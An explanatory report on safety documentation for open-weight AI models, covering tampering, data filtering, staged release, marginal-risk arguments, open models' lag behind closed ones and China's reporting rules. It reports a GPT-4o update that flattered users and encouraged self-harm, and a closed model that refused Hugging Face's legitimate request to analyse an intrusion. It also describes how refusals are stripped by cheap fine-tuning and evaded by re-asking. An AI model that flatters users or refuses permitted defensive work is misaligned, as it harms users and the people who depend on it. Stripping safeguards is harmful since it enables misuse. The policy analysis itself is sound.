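# Safety documentation for open-weight and Chinese frontier AI models

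## Open weights and the documents that come with them

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify, whether or not its code and training data are public. Meta and OpenAI in the United States, Mistral in France, and DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI in China all publish open-weight models. A developer may also release safety documentation with the weights, meaning anything it publishes about the model's risks, how it tested for them, what it found and the safeguards it applied. The amount of documentation varies widely between releases, and several major Chinese models come with almost none.

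### Weights, hosting and source code

A large language model consists mainly of numbers called weights, or parameters. During training, an algorithm adjusts billions or trillions of weights until the system can predict text well enough to write it, and much of what the model has learned is stored in them, as Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* explains. Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI unveiled in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights. Many current models use only a fraction of their weights on any given piece of text, so developers quote both the total, which determines how much memory a user needs, and the number active, which determines how much computing power. Muse Spark Open has 816 billion weights in total and 42 billion active, and two Apple desktop computers can hold all of it, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight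 Model to Date* (2026).

Most people use a model through a hosted service, such as an app or a programming interface (API), and never handle its weights. The model runs on the servers of a company, which can check who its customers are, watch for misuse, close accounts and change the model quickly. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model, then restored the previous version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. When DeepSeek (2026) phased out V4-Pro, it announced that all requests for that model would go to the newer V4.1-Flash from 14 September. These changes don't affect copies that people have already downloaded, which run on their owners' hardware without contacting the developer and cannot be recalled.

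In a middle case, a company other than the developer hosts the model. Seven outside platforms offered Muse Spark Open through their own APIs on the day of its release, and any filtering or monitoring on those platforms depends largely on the host.

The press often calls these models "open source", but most offer less than the term implies. An open-source model should come with enough code and information for outsiders to study and rebuild it, though researchers and standards groups still argue over how much of the training process a developer must disclose. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared sixteen notable open releases with the definition of the Open Source Initiative, the body that maintains the term, and found that none included the required recipe for its training data. *Beyond DeepSeek*, a Stanford policy brief by Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025), describes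 openness as a gradient, with the uncommon release of data and training code at the most open end. The missing data matters for judging risk, because someone who has all 2.8 trillion parameters of Kimi K3 still cannot tell by reading them whether its training text included, say, laboratory protocols for dangerous viruses, and must either test the model or take the developer's word.

### Which safeguards survive a download

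Developers of hosted models train them to refuse certain requests, filter out dangerous questions and answers, and monitor accounts for customers who break the rules. Once the weights are published, users can run the model without the filters or monitoring and can retrain it not to refuse. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reviews the protections that remain.

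Whoever runs the model controls its filters and monitoring. A developer can ship a filter with the weights, which Casper and colleagues think is worth doing, but a user who runs the model on their own machine can easily switch it off. The developer cannot monitor that use, because the user's prompts never reach them.

Refusals do come with a downloaded model, because training has written them into the weights. Fine-tuning, which continues a model's training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, is the ordinary way to adapt an open model to a job, but it can also strip the model's refusals or teach it harmful skills. This is a form of tampering, which means changing a released model's weights or operation so that its safeguards fail or its capabilities grow. Casper and colleagues report that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable safeguards, and that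 even fine-tuning with innocent aims can bring out harmful behaviour. They do not expect a complete defence, because enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any model's safeguards. Anti-tampering methods can at best make tampering laborious.

Developers can also intervene earlier, by removing hazardous material from the training data, so that a tamperer has to supply the missing knowledge rather than uncover it. The evidence is mixed. Casper and colleagues cite experiments in which filtering significantly reduced what models knew about biological risks, in one case using less than 1% of the training compute, but also a study of OpenAI's gpt-oss in which filtering was ineffective. The effects seem to last better when filtering removes a whole scientific field than when it targets a tendency such as toxicity. How well filtering works for skills that also have legitimate uses, as hacking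 does in cyber defence, is an open question. Moonshot AI nevertheless cut hacking data from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training before releasing the weights, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

A published score for how often a model refuses dangerous requests describes the model as the developer released it. People using a hosted model get roughly that version, but an open-weight model exists in many versions, and the people most likely to cause harm have the most reason to use one other than the developer's.

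### The documents

No fixed set of papers accompanies a release, and developers do not use the names consistently. The usual kinds are these:

| Document | What it contains | What it can tell a reader about risk |
|---|---|---|
| Model card | A short account of the model's uses, performance and limits, usually on the download page | Known weaknesses and, in some cases, safety scores |
| Technical report | The model's design, training and performance, with or without a safety section | How the developer trained refusals and what data it removed, if it chooses to say |
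| System card | A longer report on safety tests and the decision to release | What the tests found and why the developer went ahead |
| Safety framework | The developer's standing rules on which capabilities trigger which safeguards or stop a release | What the developer committed itself to before it had the results |
| Acceptable-use policy | A list of forbidden uses | Which harms the developer foresaw, but not whether the model can cause them |
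| Licence | The legal terms for using, changing and passing on the model | Who may host or sell it, and on what conditions |

The most important results for severe harm come from dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model could materially help with something like a biological weapon or a cyberattack. These results are most useful alongside a safety framework, so that readers can see what score the developer would have considered too high and check whether it kept its promises.

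Hugging Face, where most developers post their weights, keeps much of this material in one place. DeepSeek's page for V4.1-Flash has one tab for the model card and another for the files, with the licence named at the top. Meta's October release of Muse Spark Open involved more kinds of document. Meta announced that it had evaluated the model under its own safety framework and that the model met the thresholds for release. It referred readers to the model card for detailed results and promised a full evaluation report "soon", so the weights were public before the fullest document was. Similarly, KIberblick's *Mistral Large 4* (2026) notes that a detailed technical report was still to come when Mistral released the weights of Large 4 on 29 October. If a late report reveals a problem, the developer can still fix or withdraw a hosted model, but other people will already have copies of open weights.

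Staged release, in which a developer offers limited or hosted access first and publishes the weights later or not at all, leaves time for testing and writing documentation. Mistral ran Large 4 as a public preview for about three weeks before opening the weights. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* announced immediate hosted access, with weights to follow by 4 November, twelve days later. Casper and colleagues value such a stage because it can reveal unexpected uses while the developer can still change its plans. It is doubtful that twelve days is long enough for that.

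Licences became looser and have since tightened again. DeepSeek's V3, released in December 2024, limited redistribution and large-scale commercial use. R1, released a month later, used the MIT licence, which allows nearly anything, and DeepSeek has kept to MIT since. Meinhardt and colleagues found that Alibaba was also moving to looser licences. Other developers brought conditions back in the autumn of 2026. A business with more than $20 million in yearly revenue needs a separate agreement to offer Muse Spark Open through an API, according to Financial Express' *Meta Muse Spark Open is trending on social media*. Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* describes a similar threshold for companies that sell access to Kimi, and KIberblick summarises Mistral's terms as free until you sell model hosting. These clauses protect the developers' income but do nothing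 to hinder someone who wants to misuse a model in private. An acceptable-use policy does little more, since the developer has no way of seeing private use.

### The developers

Meta helped popularize open weights with its Llama models. CNA's *Meta releases open-weight Muse Spark model for coding, agentic tasks* reports that Meta released the small Muse Glimmer in August 2026 and Muse Spark Open in October. Kitson (2026) reports in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* that the company is keeping the more advanced Muse Wonder proprietary.

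OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. Casper and colleagues put its downloads at over 3 million a month. Google also publishes the weights of its Gemma models. Both companies offer their most capable systems only as hosted services.

The French company Mistral trained Large 4, a model of about one trillion parameters, on 3,800 Nvidia processors in its own European data centres.

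DeepSeek, a start-up in Hangzhou, released its R1 model in January 2025. The release shocked investors so badly that the chip maker Nvidia suffered the largest single-day loss in market value in US stock-market history. Alibaba, an e-commerce group also based in Hangzhou, makes Qwen, the most downloaded open-weight family in the world. Alibaba's newest flagship, Qwen4-Max, is not open-weight, and only smaller versions were to be released for download, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in riposte to US rivals*.

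Moonshot AI, in Beijing, makes the Kimi models. Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, makes the GLM series. Its GLM-4.6 tied for first among open models on the Chatbot Arena leaderboard in December 2025. MiniMax publishes models under its own name. Meinhardt and colleagues count all three among China's "tiger" start-ups. The Straits Times' *DeepSeek pushes out ‘faster, leaner’ updated AI model* reports that shares of Hong Kong-listed companies, including Z.ai and MiniMax, fell when DeepSeek undercut their prices in September 2026.

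A shortage of chips helps explain why Chinese laboratories give weights away. US export controls limit the computing power they can buy, and Moonshot had to stop taking new subscribers three days after it unveiled Kimi K3. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Scientific American that publishing the weights lets a developer draw on the data centres of every company that hosts the model.

### From Llama to Kimi K3 and after

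Meta released the first Llama in 2023, and many Chinese laboratories built their early models on it. Llama 3.1 405B followed in July 2024, DeepSeek R1 in January 2025 and gpt-oss in August 2025. In September 2025, Qwen overtook Llama in downloads on Hugging Face. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 17 July 2026 and promised to release the weights within ten days.

The releases then came quickly. DeepSeek released V4.1-Flash on 10 September and updated it on 17 October. Muse Spark Open followed on 15 October, Mistral Large 4 on 29 October, Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November and Amazon's Ergo on 1 December. TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026) reports that Alibaba had added a small Qwen4 model for local use by 4 December.

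Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the lag between proprietary and open-weight models. For each open-weight release, he counted the days since a publicly available proprietary model had first reached the same score on a common index. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind, R1 130, Kimi K3 95 and Kimi K3.1 Pro 64. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro led all open-weight models, and Ergo, which was 175 days behind at its release, led the American ones. Meta had claimed that position for Muse Spark Open seven weeks earlier. The index measures general ability, and companies may reach a given score in private well before they release anything. Even so, the lag is shorter than the 6 to 12 months in the earlier estimates that Casper and colleagues cite. If dangerous skills follow general ability, a capability that one company keeps behind filters and account checks could be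 available in a freely downloadable model a few months later.

Before publishing weights, a developer might owe the public more written documentation than the developer of a hosted model does, because it cannot take the release back, or less, because anyone can test the weights for themselves. In China, it may also owe documentation to the regulator, because a company that offers a generative AI service to the public there must register it with the regulator after a security assessment.

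## The case for heavier reporting when a release cannot be recalled

Those who want open-weight developers to report more argue that nobody can undo a release. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) made this argument in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, writing that a developer planning to open a highly capable model "should conduct more involved risk assessments than they would have otherwise". Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) put it more strongly in *Beyond the Binary*, a report from the Centre for Future Generations: "If a model cannot be released safely, it must not be released at all."

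Staff of the Chinese developer Z.ai have since written a framework with Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) recommends lower danger thresholds for open-weight models than for hosted ones, and worst-case tests before release. It addresses developers in general and is not a pledge about Z.ai's own releases.

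All of these arguments concern the most capable models. Seger and colleagues did not claim that any 2023 model was too dangerous to release, and Tse and colleagues ask for only simplified evaluation of models well below the frontier.

### From irreversibility to a public report

Casper and colleagues contrast OpenAI's reversal of the flattering GPT-4o update with its release of gpt-oss-120b four months later, which it could not have reversed. If evaluators had found the same fault in gpt-oss, OpenAI could have posted a corrected model. But Seger and colleagues point out that users need not install a fix, and anyone exploiting a flaw has a reason not to. A developer that waits can still publish the weights later, but it cannot take them back once they are published.

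The evidence therefore has to come earlier for an open-weight model. The developer of a hosted model can act on what it learns in the first weeks of use. The developer of an open-weight model can use later evidence to warn users and improve the next version, but not to undo the release. Irreversibility therefore makes "every pre-release action all the more important", as Zhang (2026) writes in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, a master's project at Tsinghua University. But more testing before release will still miss some flaws. Whatever checks OpenAI ran before the faulty GPT-4o update did not stop it.

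The evidence also has to cover what the model could do after other people modify it. Tse and colleagues say that prompting the model as shipped gives only a lower bound on its worst behaviour, and they want developers to estimate what a well-resourced attacker could get out of the weights. Few people have the skill to do this, but one professional team can strip the safeguards and upload the result for everyone else to download.

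Removing a model's safeguards may not take much skill. Casper and colleagues note that researchers proposing tamper-resistant training often claim that it withstands thousands of harmful training examples. When other researchers attacked these defences, the best held for several hundred steps of fine-tuning. Even if a model resists thousands of steps, an attacker may need only minutes and tens of dollars to overcome its defences.

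The argument for publishing the results, rather than keeping them private or showing them only to a regulator, is that everyone who downloads a model takes over part of the developer's role. For example, a company that fine-tunes an open-weight model to answer its customers must decide which filters to add and what to test again, since even harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusals. Customers of a hosted service leave most of these decisions to the developer, but a company running its own copy has to make them itself, and a confidential report would not help it do so.

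Outsiders also need the results to tell a careful developer from a careless one. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel observe that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks of gpt-oss, without presenting evaluations comparable to OpenAI's. The companies may have judged their models safe, but "we can only take their word for it". Publishing results is risky if the report also shows readers how to remove the safeguards. A developer can reduce that risk by publishing the scores and the attacker's budget but withholding the training examples.

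Not everyone who accepts the premise wants heavier duties specifically for open models. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which sells access to closed models, wrote in July 2026 that released weights "cannot be withdrawn". But he asked for the same mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, and said that testing should settle whether open ones are riskier. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) leaves open whether open-weight models should face special requirements or receive special exemptions. In practice Amodei's position may come close to that of Tse and colleagues, because testers have to tamper with the weights to measure the risk of releasing them.

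### What a test is worth: an illustration

An example with invented figures shows how much irreversibility can matter. A developer's new model has a 5% chance of containing a serious flaw, which would cause $1 million of harm a day while people exploit it. Someone discovers the flaw 30 days after release. If the model is hosted, the developer fixes the flaw that day and the harm stops. If people have downloaded the model, those exploiting the flaw keep their copies, and the harm continues until the model is obsolete, 600 days after release.

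Before release, the developer could run a test with a 60% chance of finding the flaw, and would fix whatever the test found. Each day of delay costs the public $0.5 million in lost benefits.

| | Hosted model | Downloaded model |
|---|---|---|
| Days of harm if the flaw exists | 30 | 600 |
| Total harm if the flaw exists | $30 million | $600 million |
| Expected harm, at a 5% chance | $1.5 million | $30 million |
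| Expected harm that the test prevents | $0.9 million | $18 million |
| Longest delay worth accepting | 1.8 days | 36 days |

The acceptable delay is twenty times longer for the downloaded model because the two durations are 600 days and 30 days. The chance of a flaw, the daily harm, the quality of the test and the losses from waiting do not change this ratio, as long as they are equal for both models.

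The 36-day figure is much less certain. If the chance of a flaw were 0.5%, the developer should wait less than four days. The wait would also be shorter if attackers could do most of the same damage with models already available. The calculation therefore supports testing an open-weight model for longer than the same model behind an API, but it does not show that any particular model needs a month of testing.

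### Releasing in stages

Staged release reduces what is lost by waiting, because people can use the model while the developer watches for problems. In the example, 30 days of hosted access would expose the flaw before the weights were released. The developer could then fix it, reducing the expected harm from $30 million to $1.5 million. A stage of about ten days, which is what Moonshot AI allowed for Kimi K3, would be too short to expose it.

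A hosted stage mainly shows how people use the model as shipped. To learn about tampering, a developer can offer a fine-tuning API, which lets customers train the model on the developer's servers. Casper and colleagues point out that a developer using this as a trial would usually leave the training data unrestricted to see realistic misuse. They also discuss releasing only some of a model's layers and keeping the rest on the developer's servers. But every exchange between the two parts slows the model down, and researchers do not yet know how easily attackers could reconstruct the missing layers.

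For frontier models that exceed a safety threshold but have clear scientific value, Özcan and colleagues suggest letting only credentialed researchers download them. They base this on the UK Biobank, which vets scientists before they can use its medical data. Another option is a sandbox, where researchers use the model without receiving its weights.

A sandbox lowers the risk of a leak. If a developer gives the weights to even a few outsiders, any one of them could leak a copy. Meta gave the first Llama to researchers case by case, and Seger and colleagues write that the weights were on the public internet a week later. When Z.ai released GLM-5.3, it started with vetted security partners in controlled settings and published the full weights last.

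### What the report would add

A report that met the demands above would contain several things that an ordinary model card lacks:

- The attacker the developer had in mind. Zhang proposes fixing six attributes before testing starts: technical sophistication, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. A reassuring result against a lone amateur says little about a funded team.
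- Tampering tests, with dangerous-capability scores before and after the attack and an account of how much data and computing power the testers used. Casper and colleagues note that researchers have no common measure of an attack's size, and that most have studied only fine-tuning. Compressing a model or merging it with another can also weaken its safeguards.
- Data filtering, including what the developer removed and how much. Casper and colleagues found it hard to compare filtering methods because model cards often leave this out. The developer should also test the filtered model with the missing information supplied. In one experiment, a model trained without knowledge of biological threats still answered questions about them when researchers put a relevant textbook or paper in front of it.
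- The release decision and its reasons. Readers would need the threshold the developer set beforehand, the result, and the alternatives it considered. Seger and colleagues add that a developer should first say why it wants to open the model at all, since limited access may serve the same purpose.
- The results of any staged release, such as who had access and for how long, what they found, and what the developer changed.

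The reasons for release matter because tests are better at revealing danger than at ruling it out. Zhang quotes the machine-learning researcher David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. The same month, Anthropic acknowledged that even after extensive evaluations it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 could help moderately resourced state weapons programmes. A developer in that position has to decide how much uncertainty to accept on everyone else's behalf, and nobody can see how it made that decision if it reports only a score.

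### Stolen and distilled models

Closed models can also spread beyond their developers' control. The files are small enough to copy and share without trace, and Seger and colleagues expected leaks to be frequent. A rival can also use distillation, which means training its own model on the answers of a stronger one. US officials accused Moonshot of doing this to Anthropic's Fable 5 when it built Kimi K3. Moonshot denied it, and Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* calls the accusation technically weak because of the dates involved. Still, if a closed model's abilities can spread beyond recall, the case for heavier reporting may apply to closed developers as well.

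A hosted model's weights may never leak, whereas publishing weights is certain to make them available to everyone. If, in the example, there is a one-in-ten chance that a thief posts the hosted model's weights on the day of release, the expected harm rises from $1.5 million to $4.35 million, and the acceptable delay rises from about two days to about five. That justifies more testing for closed models, but the delay is still much shorter than the 36 days for the open one. Poorer security would narrow the gap by making a leak more likely.

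Distillation is a weaker parallel, because it produces a different model. Anthropic's Amodei says distillation can bring Chinese developers to within a few months of the American frontier but cannot give them equal or superior abilities. It may pass on a dangerous skill, but the new model's developer still has to decide whether to publish the weights and can run the tests first.

### The cost of waiting

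Delay also keeps the model from people who would use it well. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face asked a closed American model to help analyse the intrusion. The model refused because its safeguards treated the request as hacking. Just Security reports that Hugging Face then succeeded with Z.ai's open-weight GLM 5.2, which it ran on its own machines. Researchers have a similar complaint, since some work on how models function requires direct access to the weights. Casper and colleagues themselves credit the release of DeepSeek R1 with making independent safety research on a near-frontier model possible.

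Supporters of heavier reporting can answer that Hugging Face used a model that was already public. A month's delay to the next model would have deprived it only of that model's improvements, and a staged release can give defenders access first. This is a fair answer for well-known security teams. It is weaker for small organisations that no developer has vetted for early access, and the improvements may matter a lot when the attacker has the newest model.

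The harm from delaying a release also depends on the field. In July 2026, 179 AI companies signed a letter opposing restrictions on Chinese open-weight models. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that Amodei rejected the letter's claim that open models necessarily give cyber defenders an advantage. His example was biology, where he fears that a capable model could help someone weaponise a virus quickly while a defence would take years. If he is right, delaying a model with dangerous biological skills would hinder attackers far more than defenders. In software security, where a defender can sometimes repair a weakness within hours of finding it, the same delay could do more harm than good.

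A delay also achieves less if competitors do not wait. A developer might spend 36 days testing and find that another company had published an equally capable model in the second week. Attackers could use that model instead, and the careful developer's users would have gone without the new release for over a month.

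## The case that public weights reduce the need for developer reports

People who hold the opposing view argue that the developer owes the public less paperwork because anyone can download the weights. They often combine three arguments. The verification argument is that outsiders can test the model themselves, so they don't need to trust the developer's account. The marginal-risk argument is that a model behind the frontier adds little to the harm already possible. The burden argument is that heavy duties favour rich closed laboratories and deter small or academic releases.

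Companies that publish and host open models have made parts of this case to the US government. In February 2024 the Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) asked for comments on open weights. Meta, Microsoft, GitHub and Mozilla told it to focus on marginal risk, according to the submissions in NTIA's *AI Model Weights*. The software company Databricks wanted open weights allowed "even at the frontier level".

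Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) supplied much of the academic argument in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. Like the companies, they mainly argued against restricting releases and against holding developers liable for what users do. They wanted open developers to disclose which safety practices they had adopted and which they were leaving to businesses building on their models, and they did not ask for shorter safety reports.

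### Testing the weights instead of trusting the developer

A closed model's system card describes tests that outsiders mostly cannot repeat. They can query the model through an API, but filters may block their prompts, and the developer may retire the model before anyone has checked the result. Kapoor and colleagues say such retirements have already undermined the reproducibility of research. With the weights on their own machines, researchers can rerun a test on the same model years later, study its internal workings, and measure what it can do once its refusals are removed. They need nobody's permission, so the developer cannot choose who tests the model.

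In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave a good demonstration of outside testing in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* AISI gave Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro five attempts at each of 70 hacking tasks. It also ran each model ten times against a simulated company network, where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. All twenty network runs would cost less than $500 at the developers' advertised prices. V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but AISI got round this by asking again.

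The computing was cheap, but AISI already had the tasks, simulated networks and staff, which few other groups have. Kapoor and colleagues concede that public weights make outside evaluation possible but do not guarantee that anyone will do it.

Outsiders also lack much of the information a safety report should cover. If a model refuses nearly every dangerous request on a public test, outsiders without the training data cannot tell whether the developer trained it on the test questions. With intermediate checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training, they could find out when a dangerous skill appeared and whether later training suppressed it. Kapoor and colleagues note that open developers do not commonly release training data or these checkpoints. Experiments on the weights also cannot reveal the developer's reasons, such as what result would have stopped the release.

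A more serious problem is that the public's tests come too late to stop a release. NTIA acknowledged in 2024 that evidence to justify restricting a model might arise only after its release. A developer can solve this by giving evaluators early access, but then the public depends on the developer's cooperation, just as it does with a closed model.

Public weights make a developer's report more credible because other people can expose a false score. They could also make it shorter, since a developer might reasonably leave out results that anyone can reproduce in an afternoon and focus on documenting the training data, the tests before release and the decision to publish the weights.

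### Marginal risk, step by step

A language model can give accurate information about a dangerous virus, but so can a library or a search engine. Kapoor and colleagues therefore ask how much an open model adds to the risk from closed models and older technology. An earlier Stanford policy brief had proposed the same comparison, according to *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024). Kapoor and colleagues turned the comparison into six steps and worked through two examples.

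| Step | Automated search for software flaws | Sexual images altered without consent |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Identify the threat and who poses it | Lone hackers, small groups or states seeking flaws to exploit | Individuals or online groups targeting acquaintances and public figures |
| 2. Assess the existing risk without open models | Attackers already have automated tools and need only one flaw | Photoshop and face-swapping tools; one Telegram bot made over 100,000 images |
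| 3. Assess existing defences without open models | Layered security, scanning by defenders, rewards for reporting flaws | Platforms can remove images, but the software is already widespread |
| 4. Look for evidence of marginal risk | No known case of malicious users succeeding with open models | Fine-tuned models depict specific people, are easy to use and have harmed real victims |
| 5. Ask how easily society can defend against the new risk | Defenders can use the same models | Stopping the models is infeasible, but platforms can act against tailored versions and the images |
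| 6. State uncertainties and assumptions | Defenders will keep better tools and invest in using them | Existing models will remain in use whatever safeguards later ones have |

Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk low for software flaws and considerable for the images. They also checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the six steps and found the analysis incomplete in six of the studies. None of those six could show on its own that open models had increased the danger, though the gaps did not make them wrong. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not weigh risks against benefits, so it cannot settle whether to release a model, and that it misses dangers nobody has thought of.

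NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), the main official endorsement of marginal risk, adopted a similar test. It counted a risk as marginal only if it was greater with open weights than with closed ones, greater than the risk from other technology or lesser AI models, and greater than the risk from weights already in circulation. NTIA found too little evidence to justify restrictions at the time or to rule them out for the future. It recommended that the government monitor the field and decide which models need testing before their weights become widely available, with the results made public as far as possible.

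The evidence on hacking has changed since then. In October 2026 researchers at Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks AI progress, reported that GLM-5.3 could exploit the delay between a Firefox security fix being published and reaching users' computers. According to *Open-weight models*, the model turned such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Researchers did this, not criminals, and working backwards from a fix is a different task from finding an unknown flaw. But the 2024 judgement assumed that defenders would keep the advantage, and in this case an attacker could use a published fix to attack users who had not yet received it.

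Supporters of open weights answer that defenders benefit too. Clem Delangue, head of Hugging Face, argues that a system that stops one attack can help stop millions more. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the critic Papadatos considers this overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can.

### How far open models lag

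The marginal-risk argument is strongest when open models are far behind. Epoch AI measures the gap with its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Epoch AI put the average lag at three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. AISI's figures cover only hacking.

| Estimate | Models and skills compared | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General capability | 3 months |
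| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability, since January 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI, 2025 | Cyber, open models released January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

AISI's range comes from two kinds of test. On separate hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier. On the simulated networks, it did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. AISI gives the networks less weight because it has fewer of them.

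None of these figures is exact. Epoch gives Kimi K2.6, an open model from April 2026, a score of 151.6, with a margin of error from 148 to 159. That range includes the score of GPT-5.5, a leading closed model released the same week. Other evidence suggests a longer lag. *How far behind are open models* (2026) compares public benchmarks with private ones, which developers cannot train for, and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost half. It also warns that testers often use outside hosts that may run open models badly, which would overstate the gap. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested Kimi K3 and found it well behind the leading US models at offensive hacking.

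Even a lag of seven months is much less reassuring than it was in 2024, because the closed models ahead have become more dangerous. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (February 2026) treated that model as a "High" cyber risk as a precaution. GLM-5.2 matched it on AISI's separate hacking tasks four months later. In September, OpenAI placed GPT-6 Astra in its higher category, "Critical". If the lag of four to seven months held, an open model with similar hacking skills would arrive between January and April 2027. This calculation is not a forecast, and AISI cautions that its results do not predict whether open models will repeat the large jumps that closed models made in April 2026.

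AISI describes the lag as preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best closed models can find and repair weaknesses. This benefit is real but temporary, and it depends on defenders using the time. NTIA similarly told the government to track the "policymaking runway", the time between a capability's appearance in a closed model and its arrival in an open one. A developer that wants to rely on the lag would need to report which dangerous capabilities its model has, so that others know how much of the preparation time has passed.

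### Which baseline, and whether it can rise forever

The leading closed models sit behind filters and account checks, so the risk a new open model adds depends on what it can do beyond the best model attackers could already use without those controls. A model that sets a new record for open models may add a great deal of risk even if it is six months behind the closed frontier. Kapoor and colleagues would add that closed models' safeguards also fail, and that nobody should assume a hosted release is safe. If attackers can easily get round the filters on a stronger closed model, the open one adds less risk.

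Comparing each open release with the previous one creates a different problem, because small increases in risk add up. Suppose a developer has to report only if its model raises the risk by 5% or more over the best open model available. If every new model raises it by 4%, no developer ever has to report, yet after eighteen releases the risk has doubled.

NTIA recognised part of this danger when it wrote that the existence of equally unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute another unsafe open model. Yet its own third condition compares each release with the weights already in circulation, so each release can raise the baseline for the next. OpenAI made a similar comparison before releasing gpt-oss. The six steps of Kapoor and colleagues are less exposed to this problem because the second and third assess risks and defences in the absence of open models. Their baseline still moves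 as closed models improve, but successive open releases do not raise it.

Supporters of the comparison can reply that withholding a model no more dangerous than one already in circulation protects nobody. This is a good argument for allowing the release, but a weak one for omitting the report. The eighteenth developer's report could show that the risk had doubled since the first release if it gave results against a fixed baseline as well as against the latest rival. Governments and defenders could act on that information even if the release made little difference.

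A developer also has to test its model to know that the marginal risk is low. The six steps would work quite well as an outline for a safety report. For a model that is plainly weaker than existing open ones, a page might be enough.

### Who bears the burden

Some duties are nearly impossible for an open developer to meet. Kapoor and colleagues cite liability for downstream use and strict watermarking rules, which would make developers answer for copies they cannot see or control. They want governments to assess the effect on open developers before imposing such rules. NTIA likewise thought restrictions on access to weights would impose substantial burdens and should require significant evidence of risk.

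If the rules drive developers away from open release, users are also worse off. *The United States Must Win The Global Open Source AI Race*, a late-2024 opinion piece in Just Security, argued that open models are the only way for many countries to get a technology they cannot afford to build.

Reporting on tests before release is much less demanding, because the developer still has the only copy of the model and can examine it freely. It also costs little compared with training a large model. Kapoor and colleagues estimate that the computing for Meta's Llama 2 series would cost around $6 million at early 2024 rental prices. Moonshot AI and Meta, which now publish far larger models, can afford evaluators, but a university group with a small model may not be able to, particularly for biological tests that need specialists.

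The usual solution is to require less reporting for weaker models, as Tse and colleagues do, but size is a poor guide to which models are weaker. NTIA pointed out that Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 beat the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on a number of benchmarks, and that some biological design tools have only hundreds of millions of parameters. An exemption for small models could therefore cover an academic tool with unusually dangerous capabilities. Requiring a short screening test for every release, and a full report only for models that score highly, would match the requirements to the risk better and still spare most small developers the full report.

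Closed laboratories have a commercial interest in burdening their open rivals. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) cites an anonymous source, whom Axios described as close to the Trump administration, who claimed that leading laboratories or their allies lobby for a ban on open-weight models every three to five months. That is weak evidence, and a ban is much more restrictive than a duty to report. For now, closed models face more US oversight than open ones. The White House has a voluntary scheme for reviewing certain closed frontier models for cyber risk, and The Next Web reports that it does not yet cover open models.

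## The case for reporting to the state: China's filing and security assessments

China's rules imply a different view, in which a developer owes its safety evidence to the regulator, and the regulator decides on the public's behalf whether a service may run. Chinese officials defend regulation in general but not confidential reporting specifically, so the argument has to be reconstructed mainly from the rules. The closest statement of it is an interview with Zhang Linghan, who directs an institute of AI governance at the China University of Political Science and Law, though the interview describes the system without defending it. According to *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026), an issue of Jeffrey Ding's ChinAI newsletter, the interview explains that China's frontier AI regulation does not require regular red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) and depends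 mainly on "the ethical conduct of frontier AI researchers and timely reporting to the government".

Officials describe a similar arrangement. In CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies described combining companies' self-assessments with third-party checks and spot checks by the regulator. The official scheme also includes supervision by society, but Li did not mention publishing the results.

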